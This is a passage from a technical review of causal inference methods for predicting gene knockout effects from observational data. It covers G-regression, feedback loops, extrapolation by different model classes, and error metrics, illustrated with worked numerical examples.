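Later studies have copied the procedure, sometimes without the DNA evidence. *An m5C-associated NSUN5–YBX1–CENPF programme marks melanoma cell states and immune features* runs CellOracle itself for three rounds, setting each of six regulators to zero for a knockout and to the 95th percentile of its expression for overexpression. In *Tumor-associated osteoclasts converge on a matrix-sulfation program across human bone tumors*, Lei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied cells that break down bone. They had no matching DNA data and estimated their network from expression alone. In that network, removing NFATc1, the known master regulator of these cells, lowered the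 activity of a set of 74 genes eight times as much as in randomly rewired networks. RFX8, a gene with no known role in bone, ranked first across several models, penalties and subsets of the data.

The recovery of NFATc1 is encouraging, but the comparison with rewired networks shows only that the pattern of correlations matters. A network of purely non-causal correlations could also pass this test. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that co-variation "carries no direction" and that their simulation cannot reproduce the feedback and compensation that follow a real perturbation. They present RFX8 as a candidate for experiments.

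### Regression along a known causal graph

If the analyst already knows which variables directly cause which, there is no need to stop after three rounds. Guo and Perković (2020), in *Efficient Least Squares for Estimating Total Effects under Linearity and Causal Sufficiency*, propose a method called G-regression. When the graph is fully known, it regresses each variable on its direct causes and then combines the slopes:

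total effects = Λ_AD · [(I − Λ_DD)⁻¹]_Y.

Here A is the set of knocked-out genes, and D contains the outcome and every variable that affects it through a path that avoids A. Λ_AD holds the slopes from A into D, and Λ_DD holds the slopes within D. The inverse sums over paths of every length, and the subscript Y selects the outcome's column. For a knockdown of X₁, D is {X₂, Y}. The slopes from X₁ into D are (2, 1) and the outcome's column of the inverse is (3, 1), so the total effect is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The same formula also works when the experimenter sets both genes. D then contains only Y, and the formula returns the slopes 1 and 3.

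G-regression assumes linear relationships, no hidden common causes and no loops. Guo and Perković prove that no estimator using only the variances and covariances in the data has a smaller error in large samples. In their simulations with 100 variables, 1,000 observations and four simultaneous interventions, the best alternative based on a single regression with control variables had about 12 times the squared error of G-regression and could not estimate 22 percent of the effects. G-regression's advantage was smaller, though typically still several-fold, when an algorithm had to estimate the graph from the data.

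Observational data may not determine the graph. In the example, a system in which X₂ drives X₁ fits the data equally well, even if the analyst knows that Y comes last. In that system, X₂ doesn't respond to a knockdown of X₁, so the total effect is 1 and the simple edit gives the right answer. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) describes IDA, a method that estimates the effect under every graph compatible with the data and reports the whole list, which here would contain 1 and 7. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends IDA to several simultaneous knockouts.

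Guo and Perković tested G-regression on data from DREAM4, a public challenge with simulated gene networks. They predicted expression levels in one ten-gene network after each of five double knockouts. The true network has one loop (gene 5 affects 6, 6 affects 8, 8 affects 7, and 7 affects 5), so they removed one of its four arrows at a time and gave each method the remaining network. They measured error as the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared true expression levels.

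| Arrow removed | G-regression | Joint IDA | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 6 → 8 | 26% | 33% | 81% |
| 8 → 7 | 44% | 45% | 81% |
| 7 → 5 | 34% | 45% | 81% |

G-regression does best in every row even though the simulator is not linear and the graph is slightly wrong. But part of its lead over the baseline in the last column comes from setting the two deleted genes to zero, which the other method also does. The baseline, as Guo and Perković define it, leaves them at their normal levels. The test also supplies almost the entire true network, which nobody has for a human cell.

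### Feedback loops

All five double knockouts in that test delete gene 8, which is part of the loop. Deleting it breaks the loop, so the test does not show how well the method works when a loop stays intact after the knockout.

Suppose the example contains a loop in which Y weakly represses X₂, so that X₂ := 2·X₁ − 0.2·Y + N₂. After X₁ falls by 1, the drop in Y partly restores X₂, and Y settles about 4.4 lower. Propagation with the correct slopes gives changes in Y of −1, −7 and −6.4 in the first three rounds, so stopping after the third overstates the effect by almost half. With a stronger repression of −0.5, the equations have a solution at −2.8, but the propagated changes swing more and more widely, reaching −12.25 by the sixth round.

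*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states that, in general, the rounds converge from every starting point only if the spectral radius of the slope matrix, the factor by which repeated rounds eventually shrink or enlarge a disturbance, is below 1. If the rounds don't converge, the cell may still be stable, because different dynamics can have the same equilibrium, and genes that adjust gradually could still settle at −2.8. A knockout can also change whether a network is stable, since a network with intersecting loops may be stable only while all of them are intact. *backShift* (2015) therefore limits the strength of each loop as well as the spectral radius.

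Feedback loops also distort the slopes. With the weaker repression, noise in Y feeds back into X₂, and the regression of Y on both genes gives slopes of 5.5 and −1 instead of 1 and 3. G-regression that omits the arrow from Y back to X₂ would still find the correct total effect of X₁, but it would predict that lowering X₂ by 1 raises Y by 1, when doing so lowers Y by 3.

Time-series data offer a way to handle loops. *dynGENIE3* learns how fast each gene's expression changes given the levels of the others, sets the deleted genes to zero, and runs the model forward until it settles. In every DREAM4 network, its predictions for the double knockouts correlated better with the true levels than the starting levels did, though many were still far off. The method requires time series and assumes that the system reaches a steady state, which some gene circuits never do. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties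 and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) uses the example of the repressilator, a ring of three genes that repress one another and whose expression keeps oscillating. It describes a knockout as fixing one gene's RNA at zero for all time, which changes the whole course of the other genes' expression.

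## What happens when an intervention moves inputs outside the training data

A regression can fail under an intervention even if there is no confounding and no other input responds to the change. It is enough for the intervention to move an input to values the model never saw. Suppose gene X activates the outcome along a curve that levels off:

Y := 10X²/(X² + 4) + noise,

where the noise is independent of X and averages zero. The causal function f(x) = 10x²/(x² + 4) starts at zero, climbs steeply and flattens out as it approaches 10.

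In the control cells, x ranges from 4 to 6, and over this range f rises only from 8 to 9. The straight line through the end points, y = 6 + 0.5x, stays within about 0.12 of the curve. If the noise has a variance of 1, using the line instead of the true curve raises the mean squared error by less than 1 percent, so an analyst would have little reason to doubt it. The line is also causally accurate within the data, since lowering x from 6 to 4 does lower Y by 1, as the line predicts.

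A knockout sets x to 0, where the line predicts 6 but the true average is 0. For a cell that starts at x = 5, the line predicts a fall of 2.5 when the true fall is 8.6.

### How different models continue beyond the data

A more flexible model doesn't reliably solve this. The parabola through the curve's values at 4, 5 and 6 stays within about 0.01 of the curve over the training range. At x = 0 it predicts 3.1, which is closer to the truth than the line's 6. But if someone raises the gene's expression to 12, where the true value is 9.7, the parabola predicts 6.2 and the line predicts 12, so the parabola is further off.

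The table gives idealised predictions for several kinds of model, assuming each has fitted the noiseless curve well between 4 and 6.

| Model | Behaviour below x = 4 | Prediction at x = 0 | Predicted fall from x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | drops steeply | 0 | 8.6 |
| Straight line | keeps its slope | 6 | 2.5 |
| Parabola | keeps its curvature | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Tree ensemble | stays at the edge value | about 8 | about 0.6 |
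| Gaussian process | returns to the training average | about 8.6 | about 0 |
| ReLU neural network | keeps the slope at the edge | about 4.8 | about 3.8 |

A regression tree splits the input range into intervals and predicts the average training outcome in each. All inputs below the lowest split share one interval, so the prediction stays near 8 however far x falls. A random forest averages many such trees, so its predictions never leave the range of the training outcomes, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. In that paper's forecast of the 2015 corn yield in Iowa from earlier years, the forest's root mean square error was slightly more than 10 percent higher than that of linear regression. In simulations with several response curves, *Progression* (2024) compared a random forest with three methods that can continue a trend, and the forest did worst under every shift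 beyond the training data.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, its prediction before seeing any data, and adjusts it towards the outcomes of nearby training cells. With a stationary kernel, a training cell's influence depends only on its distance from the new input. Far from the data, no cell has any influence, so the prediction returns to the prior mean. According to *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023), all regular stationary kernels behave this way.

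Analysts often centre the outcome first, which makes the prior mean equal to the training average. The model then predicts that the knockout has almost no effect. If they instead left the outcome uncentred and used a prior mean of zero, the prediction would approach 0, which happens to be correct here. The length-scale, a kernel setting, controls how quickly predictions approach the prior mean. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) gives an example with drug dissolution curves, where the fitted curve no longer rose steadily after the observations at two time points were removed. Combining trees with Gaussian processes doesn't remove the dependence on the prior. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree to avoid flat predictions, but its predictions still approach the prior mean far from the data.

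Neural networks vary more in how they behave outside the training data. Many use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the network consists of linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on curved functions and found that, outside the training data, a straight line fitted the predictions along each direction from the origin with an R² above 0.99. They also proved that the predictions of extremely wide two-layer networks approach a straight line as the input moves away from the origin.

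Zero expression is the origin of the raw data, so this theorem doesn't directly cover a knockout. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proves that the same kind of network is quadratic near the origin if all the training data lie very far from it. Analysts usually standardise the inputs, which moves the origin to the middle of the data. If x is spread evenly between 4 and 6, zero expression then lies almost nine standard deviations from the new origin, so the straight-line result is more relevant.

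Networks with different activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. The ReLU network continued roughly along the slope at the edge. The network with sigmoid activations, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The one with GELU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU, eventually grew in a straight line on both sides and reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues also report that a ReLU network trained on data around zero extrapolates |x| almost perfectly, because the function is two straight lines and the training data include the point where they meet. In the gene example, by contrast, the steepest part of the curve lies below 4, where there are no data.

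A network with many inputs may stop responding to them when they are far from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions often moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input, which for squared error is the average outcome in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed bias terms dominated the output. There were exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the model. A gene-expression network that behaved this way would predict little effect for a drastic knockout, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the gene matters little.

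Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compare regression methods directly in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. One of their seven datasets contains the heating loads of simulated buildings. They trained the models on buildings with a glazing level of up to 25 percent and predicted the heating load at 40 percent, where the observed average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25 percent. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while a Gaussian process reversed it and predicted 21.9.

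The networks' success did not carry over to the other datasets. Averaged over all seven datasets under the strongest shift, the network ensemble's root mean square error was 36 percent of the range of the outcome, compared with 19 percent for a quantile forest. Five of these shifts left the training range. The other two involved a type of engine fault absent from the training data and an air-quality sensor's first winter in use. The forest's flat predictions miss every trend, but they can't keep rising or falling in the wrong direction. How well a model extrapolates therefore depends on whether its default behaviour suits the function.

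### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

One might hope to find a better model class by using more data or a more careful selection procedure. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further assumptions about the function. The idea is easy to see in the example. Choose any number s, keep f as it is above 4, and below 4 replace it with

f(x) + s(4 − x).

The new function is continuous and equals f on the training range, but at x = 0 it equals 4s, which can be any number.

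Their theorem has four conditions:

- The causal function may be any continuous function.
- The interventions act on X, and either all of them preserve confounding or at least one removes it.
- The interventions extend the support.
- The new input values fill some open region, such as an interval, outside the training support.

The theorem holds even if the observational distribution determines f perfectly on the support, so solving the confounding problem is no way out. The proof takes an arbitrary prediction function g and constructs a world in which g fails:

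1. Choose an open region B outside the support, with a gap around it, that some intervention reaches with probability at least p.
2. Define a new causal function that equals f on the support and g + γ on B, where γ is a constant. Because there is a gap, a continuous function can join the two parts.
3. Replace f with the new function and leave everything else in the model unchanged. The observational distribution stays the same, since inputs in B never occur in it.
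4. Under the chosen intervention, g is now wrong by γ, plus noise, whenever the input falls in B. If v is the variance of the other influences on Y, the risk of g is at least pγ² − 2γ√(pv).
5. The new causal function has a risk of only v under every intervention. Making γ large enough therefore puts the worst-case risk of g above the best achievable one by any amount c.

Suppose the intervention puts half the cells in B, v is 1 and c is 100. Then γ = 15.7 is enough, since 0.5 × 15.7² − 2 × 15.7 × √0.5 is about 101, which is 100 more than the best achievable risk of 1.

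A hard intervention that sets X to 0 reaches a single point, so it does not meet the fourth condition. The same construction still works when the point lies some distance from the support, as 0 does here, because a continuous function can take any value there.

An extrapolation can still be accurate, but the theorem implies that an analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether it is. An analyst who knows that the function belongs to a narrower class can avoid this limitation, as a later section explains.

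In experiments on model selection, Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on held-out data from the training range, then checked whether the improvement carried over to new data. When the new data came from the same range, the correlation between validation and test improvements was 0.33. Under the strongest shift, it was 0.04, and the tuned model beat the default settings in 49 percent of cases.

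More data from the same range doesn't help much either. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into tables of inputs and answers, with no noise or hidden variables, and held out the 20 percent of rows with the largest answers. The best of nine standard methods for tables was TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for such tasks. Raising the number of rows per problem from 128 to 2,048 increased its share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on a random split, but by only 0.4 points on the held-out large answers. Quadratic regression got 38 percent of the large answers exactly right with just 128 rows, compared with TabPFN's 7.8 percent, probably because many of the problems involve only sums and products of a few inputs.

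### What a limit on the slope guarantees

If the analyst knows that the function cannot change too quickly, the possible error is no longer unlimited. Suppose the causal function and the prediction function both have slopes of at most K, they agree on the support, and no intervention takes X further than a distance δ from it. Moving from the nearest support point to the new input changes each function by at most Kδ. They start from the same value, so they can end up at most 2Kδ apart. Squaring this gives the bound that Christiansen and colleagues prove for the case in which every intervention removes confounding:

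excess worst-case risk ≤ 4δ²K².

The excess is the difference between the model's worst-case risk and the lowest worst-case risk that any function in the class can achieve.

In the gene example, the curve is steepest at about x = 1.15, where its slope is 3.25. The knockout moves x from the edge of the data at 4 down to 0, so δ is 4 and the bound is 4 × 4² × 3.25², or about 675. This corresponds to an error of 26 for an outcome whose average lies between 0 and 10. Keeping the predictions between 0 and 10 limits the squared error to 100, so the bound based on the slope is not useful here. It guarantees an excess below 1 only if the intervention keeps x above about 3.85.

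The bound also requires a value of K that holds outside the data, which an analyst cannot determine from the data alone. Between 4 and 6, the curve's slope never exceeds 0.8. An analyst who took this as K would get a bound of 41 and conclude that the true value at x = 0 lies between 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 and 8 + 3.2 = 11.2, when it is actually 0.

Confounding weakens the guarantee further. When only some of the interventions remove the confounding, the bound grows by 4δK√v, to about 727 if v is 1. When all of them preserve it, as shifts do, the bound for the function with the lowest worst-case risk is 12δ²K² + 32δK√v, or about 2,440 for the same v.

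### The support, the sampled range and gaps between inputs

The theorem concerns the support, but an analyst has only a finite sample, whose range can be much narrower. If X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its support is the whole number line, so with unlimited data a flexible regression would learn the average outcome at −4. But only about one cell in 30,000 has a value of −4 or lower, so a sample of 10,000 cells will probably contain none. Christiansen and colleagues note that any finite dataset lies within a bounded region, and that predicting beyond it requires restrictions on the function even when the support has no limits.

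With one input, a histogram shows where the data end. With many inputs, there are far too many combinations for the data to cover. If each of nine genes can have low, medium or high expression, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The RPE1 dataset has only 11,485 control cells, so more than 8,000 combinations must be empty even if no two cells share one. Rocha and colleagues describe the same growth in terms of accuracy. Cutting a ReLU network's largest error on a curved function to a quarter takes about twice as many linear pieces along each input, or about 512 times as many in total for nine inputs.

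Checking each input separately doesn't reveal which combinations of inputs are missing from the training data. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 82 percent of the held-out rows had every main input within its own training range. Most of these rows had answers larger than any in the training data because they combined the inputs in new ways. Missing combinations can cause errors even when the function being predicted is linear. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input was constant or some inputs took values of only one sign. A linear regression can work with less varied data, because it needs only enough variation to determine each slope.

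The Mahalanobis distance is a common check on all inputs together. It measures how far a point lies from the average of the data, in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. It can miss gaps in the data. For example, if half the cells have x near 2 and the other half near 8, the value 5 has a distance of zero although no cell is near it. A change in one input may also be hard to detect when there are many inputs. With 100 uncorrelated genes, the squared distance of a typical control cell is about 100, give or take 14. Moving one gene to three standard deviations from its average raises the typical squared distance only to 108.

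Kasahara, Peters and Xu used this distance in their study of ships' fuel consumption, *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026). They treated a large distance as a warning but did not treat a small one as assurance. Their machine-learning models predicted total annual fuel use to within a few percent. But when the researchers changed the ships' speed in the models, predicted fuel use hardly changed, whereas in the standard engineering calculation engine power rises with the cube of speed. For dry bulk ships, this difference reversed the conclusion about whether slowing down is worthwhile.

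Tree-based models predict a flat response outside the range of their training data, but Kasahara and colleagues found that extrapolation explained only a modest part of the flat response in these models. The kinds of measurement error they considered plausible did not reproduce it either. Their benchmark is a calculation rather than an experiment, so the size of the models' error is uncertain. A weak predicted response to an intervention may therefore have causes other than distance from the training data, and an analyst should check whether the response is already wrong within the range of that data.

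### A wrong slope multiplied by distance

In the earlier confounded example, where a hidden regulator raises both genes, the causal function is a straight line with slope −1, so extrapolating it would be harmless at any distance. The model's predictions fail because it extrapolates the fitted line, which has slope 1.7.

Suppose an intervention sets X to −4. The model predicts −6.8, but the average outcome is +4, so the prediction is off by 10.8. Squaring this gives 116.6, and the other influences on Y add their variance of 8.4, for a risk of about 125. The risk of the causal function is 8.4. For any value x, the model's risk is

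8.4 + (2.7x)²,

which is 15.7 at x = −1, 37.6 at x = −2 and 125 at x = −4. The error in the slope is 2.7 throughout, but each further step from the average adds it to the prediction again, and squaring makes the risk grow faster still. A shift of −4, which keeps the link to the hidden regulator, gives a similar risk of about 118.

Flat extrapolation would limit the error here. A tree whose lowest interval has an average x of −2.5 would predict about −4.3 for X = −4, with a risk of about 76, but it would still get the direction of the effect wrong.

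When the true relationship is curved and the fitted slope is also confounded, the two errors may add up or cancel. In the example of the levelling-off curve, if a hidden cause lowers the fitted slope by 1.2, from 0.5 to −0.7, the line still passes through 8.5 at x = 5 but predicts 12 at x = 0. That prediction is twice as far from the truth as the unconfounded line's prediction of 6.

If the bias is +1.2 instead, the fitted line is y = 1.7x. It correctly predicts 0 at x = 0, although its slope is more than three times the true slope within the data. An analyst who tested this model only against a complete knockout would find no error. But lowering x from 6 to 4 reduces Y by 1, while the model predicts a reduction of 3.4. A partial knockdown to x = 2 would also reveal the error, since the model predicts 3.4 and the true average is 5.

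## How the error from observation to intervention is measured

A model's measured error depends on the intervention tested and the error measure used. Some measures compare the predicted effect of an intervention with its true effect, others compare prediction errors before and after the intervention, and a few depend only on whether the model ranks interventions correctly.

The table applies five measures to the earlier example, in which a hidden regulator makes the fitted slope 1.7 although the causal slope is −1. The intervention randomises X without changing its distribution.

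| Measure | Fitted function, 1.7X | Causal function, −X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias | −2.7 | 0 | −1 |
| Relative squared error | 0.88 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interventional risk ÷ observational risk | 14.1 | 1 | 2.35 |
| R² on control cells | 0.72 | −1.1 | 0 |
| R² when X is randomised | −0.67 | 0.11 | 0 |

### Errors in the size of an effect

Relative bias is the predicted effect minus the experimental effect, divided by the experimental effect. If raising X by 1 lowers Y by 1 but the model predicts a rise of 1.7, the relative bias is (1.7 + 1)/(−1) = −2.7. A value of 0 means the prediction is exact, −1 means the model predicts no effect, and anything below −1 means the model predicts an effect in the wrong direction. According to *Integration of Moderation and Mediation in a Latent Variable Framework*, researchers running simulation studies typically accept a relative bias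 of up to 10 percent either way.

For the curve that levels off, the straight line predicts that a knockout from x = 5 lowers the outcome by 2.5, but the true fall is 8.6. The relative bias is about −0.71, so the line underestimates the effect by 71 percent. The same line has a relative bias of −0.59 for a knockdown from 5 to 2, and 0 for lowering x from 6 to 4. A relative bias therefore means little unless the analyst also states the intervention.

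Papers also divide the error by different quantities. *Re-expressing coefficients from regression models for inclusion in a meta-analysis* divides by the absolute value of the true effect, which would turn −2.7 into +2.7. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, fitted regressions on 10,691 control cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line, and applied them to cells in which a knockdown had lowered one of the inputs. They then divided the absolute value of the average prediction error by the outcome gene's average expression in control cells.

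Schultheiss and Bühlmann report errors of about 2 to 15 percent, but a low error on this measure doesn't mean that the model predicted the effect of the knockdown. If a knockdown lowers a gene's expression from 10 to 9.5 and the model predicts 10, the error is 5 percent, although the model has missed the entire effect. The model also receives the input values measured after the knockdown, so the test doesn't show whether it could have predicted the effect in advance. Schultheiss and Bühlmann also urge caution because most of the knockdown cells lie outside the support of the training data.

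When the true effect is zero, relative bias is undefined. In the earlier example of a gene X₂ that responds to the outcome, the regression predicts a change of 0.91 per unit of X₂, but the true change is 0. For most pairs of genes, the true effect is probably zero or close to it. Leaving these pairs out would remove the cases in which a confounded model predicts an effect that does not exist. One alternative is to divide the error by the standard deviation of the outcome, as *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) does when comparing observational studies with randomised trials. The error for X₂ is then 0.91 standard deviations.

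Averaging relative bias over many genes lets opposite errors cancel. A model that overestimates one effect by 80 percent and underestimates another by 80 percent has an average relative bias of zero. Taking the median of the absolute values avoids this and also limits the influence of a few genes whose relative bias is enormous because their true effects are tiny.

Janzing's relative squared error copes with zero effects because its denominator includes the error itself:

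‖a′ − a‖² / (‖a′ − a‖² + ‖a‖²).

Here a is the list of causal slopes, a′ is the list of fitted slopes, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The score is 0 when the fitted slopes are exactly right and 0.5 when they are all set to zero, and it approaches 1 as the error grows. In the confounded example, the score is 7.29/(7.29 + 1) = 0.88. The earlier regression on both a cause and an effect of the outcome had fitted slopes of 0.17 and 0.83, while the causal slopes were 1 and 0. Its score is 0.58, which is worse than setting every slope to zero, even though its R² is 0.92.

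Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a fitted slope of −3.7 would get the same score as 1.7, 0.88, even though only −3.7 has the right direction. A model whose fitted slopes are all twice the true ones scores 0.5, the same as a model that predicts no effects. The score also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording X₂ in units ten times smaller would shrink its slope from 0.83 to 0.083 and improve the score from 0.58 to 0.41 without changing any predictions.

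### Errors in prediction

The risk ratio is the interventional risk divided by the observational risk. In the confounded example it is 15.69/1.11 = 14.1, so estimating the error in the experiment from the held-out error on control cells alone would underestimate it by a factor of 14.

The wrong slope accounts for only part of the rise in risk. Even the risk of predicting the average of Y for every cell rises under intervention, because X's repression of Y no longer offsets some of the hidden regulator's influence. Comparing the two functions within the experiment isolates the error in the fitted function, which has 15.69/8.4 = 1.87 times the risk of the causal function there.

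The ratio also depends on the noise in the outcome. With a noise variance of 1, the line fitted to the levelling-off curve has a risk of about 1 on control cells and 37 after a knockout. If the noise variance were 100, the line's risk would rise from about 100 to 136, and the ratio of 1.36 would make the line look robust.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the risk to the variance of the outcome. The fitted function has an R² of 0.72 on control cells, but this falls to 1 − 15.69/9.4 = −0.67 when the experimenter randomises X. The negative value means that predicting the average would be better. Even the causal function reaches only 0.11 when X is randomised, because X accounts for 1 of the 9.4 units of variance.

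That ceiling depends on how widely the experimenter varies X. If X had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the causal function would make the same errors, but its R² would be 0.92. If the experimenter set X to one value in every cell, even a perfect causal prediction would have an R² of 0. Interventional R² values from different experiments are therefore hard to compare without knowing each experiment's outcome variance and the highest R² that any function of the inputs could reach.

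For models that predict categories, *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses the relative accuracy drop: observational accuracy minus interventional accuracy, divided by observational accuracy. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained a neural network to recover a binary variable A from the position of a point in the plane. The position also depends on a second variable, B, which always equals A in the observational data but is set by a coin toss under the intervention. Only 400 of the 40,000 training points came from the intervention.

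Accuracy for A fell from 99.97 percent on observational data to 58.56 percent on interventional data, a relative drop of 0.41. This drop understates the failure, because the network did no better than always guessing 1, which is correct in 60 percent of cases.

A small drop can also come from a model that was never accurate. When half the training data were interventional, the average drop was 0.06 for a method called TEP and 0.08 for RepLIn, Sreekumar and Boddeti's own method. But TEP's accuracy on interventional data was 59 percent, compared with 88 percent for RepLIn.

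With several interventions, researchers often report the worst-environment error, the highest mean squared error in any test environment. Yang and colleagues simulated an outcome with one cause and one effect among the inputs, then created three test environments by changing only how the effect responds to the outcome. Least squares had an error of 2.86 under the training conditions and 9.17, 8.93 and 13.86 in the test environments. The causal function's error was about 4.01 in all four. The causal function therefore had the lower worst-environment error, even though it predicted less well under the training conditions.

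This measure depends heavily on which environments the test includes. For their test on RPE1 cells, Yang and colleagues followed Shen and colleagues in using the 50 held-out knockdowns on which least squares, fitted to control cells, had the largest errors. This is a reasonable stress test for least squares, but it biases the comparison against least squares because other methods may fail on knockdowns that were left out. In one comparison, they also report each method's lowest error on the test environments across a range of settings. An analyst who had to choose the settings in advance might not do as well.

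The maximum of many noisy risk estimates is also higher, on average, than the true maximum. Suppose a model's true risk is 1 in each of 50 environments, and each environment contains 200 cells with normally distributed errors. The standard error of each estimate is then about 0.1, and the highest of the 50 estimates will average about 1.22.

### Correlation between predicted and measured changes

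An analyst who only needs to know which knockdowns have the largest effects can correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones, but the correlation ignores errors in scale. For knockdowns from x = 5 to 4, 2 and 0 on the levelling-off curve, the line predicts changes of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and the true changes are −0.6, −3.6 and −8.6. The correlation is 0.99 and the line ranks the effects correctly, although it underestimates the largest by 71 percent. But in the confounded example, the correlation across interventions of different sizes is −1.

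Correlating predicted and measured expression levels, instead of changes in expression, makes almost any model look good. If three genes have levels of 10, 50 and 100 in control cells and 8, 55 and 90 after a knockdown, a model that predicts no change achieves a correlation of 0.99, because the levels differ much more between genes than they change after the knockdown.

### Noise in the experimental benchmark

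Relative bias divides by the experimental effect, which is itself an estimate with error. Suppose the true effect is −1 and the experiment has a standard error of 0.5. A model that predicts exactly −1 has a relative bias of +1 if the experimental estimate is −0.5, but −0.33 if it is −1.5. These two estimates are equally likely, but the resulting biases don't average to zero. An experimental estimate near zero would make the relative bias very large.

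Keeping only statistically significant effects creates a new bias. In this case, the experiment reaches significance about half the time, and the significant estimates average about −1.4. Compared with that average, the perfect model appears to underestimate the effect by more than a quarter.

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) gives confidence intervals that allow for sampling error in both the observational and the experimental estimates. A significance test of the difference is not enough to show that the two agree. If the experiment gives −0.9 with a standard error of 0.5, a model's prediction of no effect doesn't differ significantly from that estimate, but the model may still have missed the entire effect. Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*,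 say that choosing a criterion for agreement is a common difficulty in such comparisons.

When the aim is only to find the better of two models, the benchmark's noise matters less. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, work with the difference between two models' mean squared errors. Writing τ for the true effect and τ₁ and τ₂ for the predictions, it is the average of

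τ₁² − τ₂² − 2(τ₁ − τ₂)τ.

The τ² terms cancel in the difference between two squared errors, so an error in τ changes that difference only in proportion to its size. In the confounded example, a prediction of 1.7 has a squared error of 7.29, and a prediction of no effect has a squared error of 1. Independent noise with a standard error of 0.5 in the benchmark raises these to 7.54 and 1.25 on average, but the average difference stays at 6.29.

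Some errors in the benchmark come from the intervention. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that knocking out a gene does not always succeed, and that the gene's measured activity afterwards is neither constant nor zero. If a knockout fails, the experiment shows little effect, so a correct prediction looks like an overestimate.

### Scoring the knocked-down gene

Many models predict the expression of every gene after a knockdown, including the gene that the knockdown targets. A blog post, *We predict that the transcript abundance from the gene we are knocking down…* (2025), argues that the targeted gene should not count toward a model's error. The targeted gene's expression usually changes far more than other genes' expression, because an artificial repressor overrides its normal regulation. Predicting this change requires no knowledge of how genes affect one another.

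Suppose a score covers 20 genes. The targeted gene falls by 4 and the other 19 each move up or down by 0.5. Model A predicts the fall of 4 and no other change. Model B predicts no change in the targeted gene, but it predicts the other 19 changes in the right direction at half their true size. The table shows what share of the squared changes each model explains.

| Genes in the score | Model A | Model B |
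|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 77% | 17% |
| Without the targeted gene | 0% | 75% |

The post cites work by two groups in which including or excluding the targeted gene changed how models compared. The risk is greatest when a score uses only the 20 genes with the largest changes, since the target is often among them. The target has less effect on an average over thousands of genes.

The post's remedy is to give every model the targeted gene's measured expression after the intervention, or zero for a knockout, and to score only the predictions for the other genes. This also matches the causal question of how the rest of the cell responds once the gene is at a given level.

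Even when the targeted gene is excluded, the choice of genes to evaluate can determine which model has the lower error. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a benchmark of perturbation predictions, shows that a model that predicts no effects can have a lower mean squared error than a correctly specified one. This happens when the true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With a noise variance of 1 and 50 perturbed training samples, estimating an effect adds an average of 0.02 to the squared error. Ignoring an effect of 0.1 adds only 0.01, but ignoring an effect of 0.5 adds 0.25. If 98 of 100 genes have the small effect and two have the large one, the no-effect model has a lower average error across all 100 genes but a much higher error on the two that respond most.

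### How the choice of knockouts favoured causal models

The selection of experiments can distort a comparison as well. Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, re-examined tests on the yeast data of Kemmeren and colleagues, in which methods designed for causal questions had outperformed ordinary regression. The data cover 6,170 genes, measured in 262 unaltered samples and 1,479 knockout samples, each lacking a different gene. A method ranks all of the roughly 38 million ordered pairs of genes by how likely the first gene is to affect the second. The knockout samples can be used to check about a quarter of these pairs. Long and Ha counted an effect as real if the second gene's expression fell outside its range in the unaltered samples, as it did for about 6 percent of the tested pairs.

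The study compared the lasso with two causal methods. Invariant causal prediction looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same with and without knockouts. The causal Dantzig estimates slopes from differences in covariances between samples with and without knockouts. For each outcome gene, the lasso selected four inputs, and the causal methods were limited to the same four. The result of each knockout was left out of the data used to predict it.

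At first, the causal methods did as well as earlier studies had reported. All of the top five pairs from invariant causal prediction were real effects, as were four of the top five from the causal Dantzig. The probability of picking five real effects at random is below one in a million.

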